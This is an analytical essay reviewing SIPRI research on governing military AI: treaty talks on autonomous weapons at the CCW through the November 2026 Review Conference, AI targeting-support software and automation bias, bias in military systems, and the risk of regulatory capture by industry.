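Most interviewees thought a treaty would have the greatest impact but was unlikely soon. Guidance on how existing law applies to AWS, which Britain proposed in 2022, would be easier to agree on. It could be an expert manual like those on naval and cyber warfare, though some worried that such manuals reflect only the practice of richer countries. A standing panel could follow the technology and collect reports from states. Blanchard and Goussac found that people considered such a panel feasible and low-risk, presumably because it would not have to ban anything.

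They recommended no single solution. Their main finding was that states weigh many considerations in private but rarely express them in public, so the debate falsely seems to offer only a choice between negotiating a treaty and not negotiating one. They also found some common ground among states, including broad agreement that the CCW was a suitable place to continue the talks, and blamed the lack of progress on a shortage of political will and leadership. They thought states were missing a chance to connect the talks on AWS with those on military AI in general.

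Their recommendations follow the findings fairly closely. They recommend that states develop positions on the whole range of options, be as open about them as they can, and take account of the risks that AWS share with other uses of AI in decisions about force. They also recommend that states wanting an agreement of any kind, in any forum, build on the rolling text. This is the most practical advice, because it protects years of drafting even if the CCW fails. The advice about openness fits less well with their own diagnosis. If the problem is a lack of political will, a government that doesn't want limits on its weapons can say so openly and nothing will change.

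### "Ban or bust"

In 2026, before states had made their decision, Blanchard took the argument to a wider audience in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, an opinion piece for Transformer, a publication that covers AI. He argued that the war in Ukraine had shown that autonomous weapons were already being used in battle, but policymakers were stuck on whether to negotiate a binding treaty. In his view, this "ban or bust" framing gave them too narrow an idea of success and concealed how much they agreed on. He allowed that a franker discussion might instead reveal that they were further apart than anyone had thought. He again asked states to be more open, but did not mention building on the rolling text.

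Supporters of a treaty can answer that by then the choice really was simple. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations and were ready to begin. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported 76 such states a year later, 70 of them parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Once a text exists, states learn through negotiation which of their many concerns they can reconcile. Exploring every option first takes time, during which armies buy the weapons, train with them and come to depend on them, so states that want no limits have good reason to welcome more discussion.

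This is a strong reply, and Blanchard's article does not really deal with it. However, the same figures partly support his argument that some governments stood between the two camps. Automated Decision Research noted that some of the 76 had not yet explicitly backed a binding treaty, and the 42 had asked for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying its legal force. But it was unclear whether the governments in the middle could achieve anything at the CCW, which needs everyone's consent. Blanchard's article misleadingly says that states would "vote" on their next step at the end of the year, when those governments cannot outvote the ones at the edge.

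### What states decided in November 2026

Two months after the GGE adopted its final report, the parties to the CCW met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called in 2024 for a binding treaty by 2026. In a video message, he urged delegates to move towards negotiating one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Midway through the week, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

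The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account is partly second-hand because some of the talks took place behind closed doors. He says a clear majority at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but on the last night its supporters gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three.

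States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Activists saw the agreement as two more years of delay.

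Blanchard and Goussac did not predict whether states would renew the GGE's mandate, but wrote that if states did, they could keep it as it was, change its scope, or turn it into a mandate to negotiate. The result is somewhere between a renewal and a negotiation. Since 2023 the GGE's task had been to formulate "elements of an instrument", and states have now agreed to work on the instrument itself, which is some progress. The officials who had told Blanchard and Goussac that geopolitics and the consensus rule made a binding treaty unlikely in the short term were right.

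The night's events give less support to the idea that "ban or bust" thinking was holding the talks back. If Løvold's account is accurate, the treaty's supporters were willing to consider almost any compromise, including a text that was no longer a mandate for a treaty. Russia rejected that too, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. That fits the study's other explanation, a lack of political will, much better.

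Løvold concludes that states serious about the subject must now go elsewhere. The obvious place is the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on LAWS by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). That majority is a weaker basis for a treaty than it looks, because the version a committee of the Assembly had approved a month earlier asked the CCW to complete its work with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). A government can vote for that without wanting to negotiate in the Assembly.

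Many governments had also told Blanchard and Goussac that they did not want to start a formal process in New York while the one in Geneva might still succeed. The new mandate gives them the same reason to wait until 2028. A group of willing states could instead write a treaty outside the UN, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, but most of those interviewed thought this unlikely or undesirable until every UN option had failed. When Britain, which had stockpiles of cluster munitions, decided to support the draft treaty on them, it helped bring in other countries that had the weapons. An AWS treaty may not get similar help.

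## At SIPRI: targeting software, bias and the influence of industry

While diplomats in Geneva debated weapons that attack by themselves, armies were already using AI that the talks did not cover. Israel reportedly had software that proposed targets in Gaza, and there were similar reports from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Such software is called an AI-enabled decision support system (AI-DSS). Dorsey and Bo (2025) observed in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that these systems had received little attention compared with autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun (June 2025) compared the two technologies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* to help states decide whether to address them together.

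### Two ways to attack the wrong truck

Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases. Commanders set goals, their staff identify targets and choose weapons, forces carry out the attack, and someone assesses the result. An AWS works only during the attack. An AI-DSS can help in every phase, though they thought its use in setting goals was still mostly aspirational. It might flag something in a video, predict where enemy troops will move or recommend a target. One American start-up advertised a chatbot that would help choose munitions. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly uses phone location data to alert its operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place.

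Suppose a commander wants to destroy rocket launchers hidden in a farming district, and a farmer's truck loaded with irrigation pipes looks a lot like one.

With an autonomous weapon system (AWS), the commander decides beforehand what counts as a target, where the weapon may search and for how long. If the weapon finds a truck that matches its stored profile of a launcher, it attacks without anyone looking at the truck first. The commander judges before the launch that the attack will be lawful, but that judgement is out of date if families fleeing a nearby town drive into the search area an hour later, while the weapon is still searching. Safeguards for AWS therefore either narrow the weapon's task in advance or let a supervisor stop it.

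An AI-DSS goes through drone footage and other intelligence and puts the truck on a list of suspected launchers. An analyst checks the entry, an officer approves the strike and a gun crew fires. The software has made the same mistake as the weapon, but the mistake harms nobody unless people believe it and act on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore call the risk from an AWS direct and the risk from an AI-DSS indirect. The most important safeguard for an AI-DSS is that people can challenge or disregard its output.

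In practice they may not be able to. People tend to trust an automated system over their own judgement, which psychologists call automation bias, and armies buy this software largely for its speed. An analyst with a hundred entries to check and twenty seconds for each will approve most of them. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an AI-DSS used like this effectively becomes an AWS. They cite Israel's Gospel system, which recommends targets in Gaza. A person formally authorises each strike, but the system is reportedly geared to moving from recommendation to attack with as little friction as possible.

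The word "indirect" may make the risk sound milder than it is. An AWS that mistakes pipes for rockets can hit only the trucks it encounters, but a faulty target list can spread the same mistake to every weapon an army has. A careful analyst can't always catch the mistake. Blanchard and Bruun point out that these systems are supposed to simplify the battlefield, so they leave things out even when they work properly. If the software has filtered out the irrigation canal beside the truck as clutter, the analyst loses the best clue to what the pipes are for.

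An operator can also turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon without changing its hardware. The American Patriot missile system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that policymakers should look at how people use a system, what it is connected to and who may authorise it to do what.

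Blanchard and Bruun cite Blanchard's 2022 paper with Taddeo, but they describe AWS as weapons that identify, select *and* apply force to targets, whereas the earlier, broader definition used "or". The change is sensible because the old wording might have counted some targeting systems as AWS, leaving less to compare between the two.

The same rules of IHL apply to both technologies, but states might not review them in the same way. An AWS clearly needs a legal review under Article 36, but it is less clear whether an AI-DSS does. The ICRC argues that states should review any AI-DSS that they build into a weapon or that influences how they use one. Without such a review, lawyers might examine the gun that fires at the truck but not the software that picked the truck out. AI-DSS also depend on collecting a lot of data about people, which raises questions of human rights law that the AWS debate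 has largely neglected. Blanchard and Bruun leave human rights and ethics for further work.

### Where states could discuss it

Blanchard and Bruun offer governments three approaches. One is to add AI-DSS to the existing talks on AWS, where delegates have spent a decade discussing how people work with automated weapons. But the GGE has deliberately stayed neutral about which technology a weapon uses, so it might overlook problems specific to AI, such as poor data. It would also have to choose between discussing a few systems that closely resemble AWS and discussing a range of software too wide to cover in detail.

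States could instead open a new process, perhaps a working group within an existing body, and borrow from the regulation of AI in fields such as healthcare and policing. This would take time and money, and might leave states with two conflicting sets of rules for a system like the Patriot. Or they could take no specific approach to AI-DSS and rely on general agreements about military AI, which would be flexible but probably too vague to address a problem like the analyst's twenty seconds.

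According to Blanchard and Bruun, the facts could justify any of these, and the choice will depend on political appetite. They recommend that states consider a dedicated process, apply what they have learned from AWS, and commission research on what the AWS debate left out. This advice is cautious, since a government could follow all of it without restricting any software. Their own comparison supports the firmer conclusion that rules for weapons alone will leave a gap. Such software also makes it harder to apply the distinction that the GGE's chair drew in September 2026 between a formation that people pick out and a category of target. If software suggests the formation and an officer approves it in seconds, it is unclear whether people have picked it out.

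States have since moved towards discussing military AI in general. On 30 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, adopted a resolution mandating structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. Governments are due to discuss there what they want policy to achieve, which they have not yet agreed in any forum. Unless they set aside time for targeting software, the dialogues will be closest to the approach of not treating it separately. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in 2023, also cover military AI in general and continue alongside the UN's work.

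### How bias gets into a military system

Blanchard and Bruun had already looked closely at bias, one reason why software might pick the wrong target, in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They noted that states often brought up bias in their meetings but rarely discussed it in depth. Part of the trouble was that the word has two meanings. Some experts use it neutrally for any skew in a system's performance, so that a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London. Others use it only for unfairness to groups of people. Blanchard and Bruun suggested that states adopt the second meaning, under which a military system is biased if its skewed performance leads it to treat people differently, without justification, according to characteristics such as race, gender or class.

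They trace bias to society, to the development of a system and to its use. One of their examples is software that identifies buildings protected by IHL but was trained on data in which Western architecture, such as Western churches, is presented as typical of all civilian buildings. The bias begins in society, where people have photographed and catalogued Western buildings more than others. Developers can make it worse in how they label the pictures or by testing the system only on similar ones. It does the most damage when an army uses the software in a country where places of worship look different. The software may then fail to recognise a shrine next to a target, and an officer who trusts it will approve a strike that the law forbids.

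Better data would help in this case, but not always. If security forces have always watched one district more closely than others, an accurate record will show more suspects there, and software trained on it will direct them back to the same district. Removing sensitive details from the data may not help either, because a learning system can use other patterns in their place. Developers sometimes create the problem by using a stand-in for something they cannot measure. A system that treats a person's age and sex as signs of being a combatant will put young men at risk whatever they are doing.

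The harm extends beyond targeting. Software that estimates civilian casualties may fail to account for people in wheelchairs if its data contain none. A relief agency that uses phone activity to judge where people need help may overlook places where few people have phones.

Blanchard and Bruun do not keep strictly to their proposed definition. They also count as bias the errors of a threat-detection tool trained in the countryside and used in a city. Such errors are serious, but they need not treat any social group worse than another. The distinction matters because states could fix the unfairness and still have a dangerous system, such as one that mistakes civilians for fighters equally often in every ethnic group.

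*Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI*, from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, argues that states should stop putting AI into military systems, since the harms are well known from civilian life and the benefits are merely asserted. The benefits are hard to demonstrate because armies publish little about how well these systems work. Another objection is that officers may trust a system more, and use it more often, once its bias has been corrected. However, armies already use such software, and an account of how it fails is useful both to those who want to ban it and to those who want to improve it.

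### AutoPractices

AutoPractices, a European Research Council-funded project that the University of Southern Denmark's Centre for War Studies runs with SIPRI, starts with the people who build and use these systems. Its first output was the two institutions' *Map of Practices* (2025). SIPRI credits Blanchard with a significant contribution to the project but does not specify which parts were his.

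The researchers used surveys, interviews and workshops to ask people from different professions and countries what helps humans keep control of military AI. They sorted the answers into eight themes, including giving people the authority to decide and the means to intervene, training them, testing systems and assessing risks throughout a system's life. The resulting map was a step towards a practical toolkit, which SIPRI expected later in 2025.

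The project's organisers call this governing "from the bottom up", and they turned to it partly because governments were making so little progress from the top down. An army can change its training or approval procedures without waiting for a treaty. But the map lists practices that people believe are helpful, which is weaker evidence than a trial showing, say, that analysts with more training caught more of the software's mistakes. The practices are also voluntary, so an army can drop them when they matter most, which is when they slow down an attack.

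### Companies in the room

In 2025 SIPRI followed up the work on bias with an expert workshop on its legal implications. SIPRI listed the data-analysis company Palantir and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among the participants. Private companies develop much of the AI that armies use, and sometimes help to operate it. In *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), an essay SIPRI published on 26 November, Blanchard and Bruun asked what happens when such companies also help to write the rules. They drew on a new SIPRI report, *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*.

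Many governments want companies involved in making rules for military AI. In 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI from industry as well as from states and others. A document from the 2026 REAIM summit urges states to work more closely with industry to put principles into practice. States hope companies will keep the rules technically realistic and then follow them.

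There is a good case for this. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, points out that companies make the design choices that shape these systems long before any army deploys them. A diplomat who has never seen how a targeting model fails may write a rule that misses the failure. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. A requirement to test the model in the desert first might prevent this, but a rule that only required a person to approve each target would not, because the person might trust the model.

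Blanchard and Bruun accept that industry has much to offer, but they worry about regulatory capture. The term usually means that an agency comes to serve the industry it should regulate. No international agency regulates military AI, so they use it for a looser process in which companies gain undue influence over policies, norms and standards. This can start before any rules exist, because a company that helps to define the problem also narrows the range of solutions.

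States have replied that they alone should make decisions about governance. Blanchard and Bruun think this does not guarantee independence. Suppose governments wanted to set a minimum time for an officer to check each target that software recommends. If only the manufacturer had test results on how long a proper check takes, governments could choose any number but would probably choose the manufacturer's. They would be in much the same position as an officer who has the final say on a target but no way to question it.

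Blanchard and Bruun think states need "informed authority", which includes the ability to set the terms on which companies take part. That means having enough expertise of their own to judge a company's advice. Independent reviews of draft rules and watchdogs with access to the evidence would help. Such sources weaken the counterargument about technical knowledge, which shows that states need engineers but not that the engineers must work for the seller. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* itself looks to the AI research community for this expertise. But outside researchers cannot test a secret system they have never seen, so states will still need information from the companies that make it.

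As customers, governments are in a strong position to demand that information. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2026, Goussac and Boulanin recommended that states publish clear expectations for suppliers and build their commitments on responsible AI into their procurement. A defence ministry could refuse to buy targeting software unless the company handed over its test results. Some ministries will hesitate if they fear a rival will get the technology first.

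Bruun and Goussac's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) raised a related concern about design, that states might depend too heavily on industry to make military AI lawful. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* (2026) is much harsher. It finds that technology companies and arms makers are merging into a new military-industrial complex and that companies have abandoned their own ethical limits. If so, a company's promise to follow the rules offers little assurance unless someone can enforce it.

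SIPRI has to manage the same risk in its own work. In September 2026 it held a closed meeting on lawful military AI for officials, companies, academics and international organisations. SIPRI (2026) named no companies in its public notice. People probably speak more frankly in private, but outsiders cannot tell what the companies asked for or whether anyone challenged them.

The problem will be larger at the dialogues in Geneva. A major military power can use its own engineers and test data to check a company's account, but many other governments cannot. A standing panel of experts, which officials told Blanchard and Goussac would be feasible for AWS, could give those governments another source of advice if its members did not depend on the same companies for funding.
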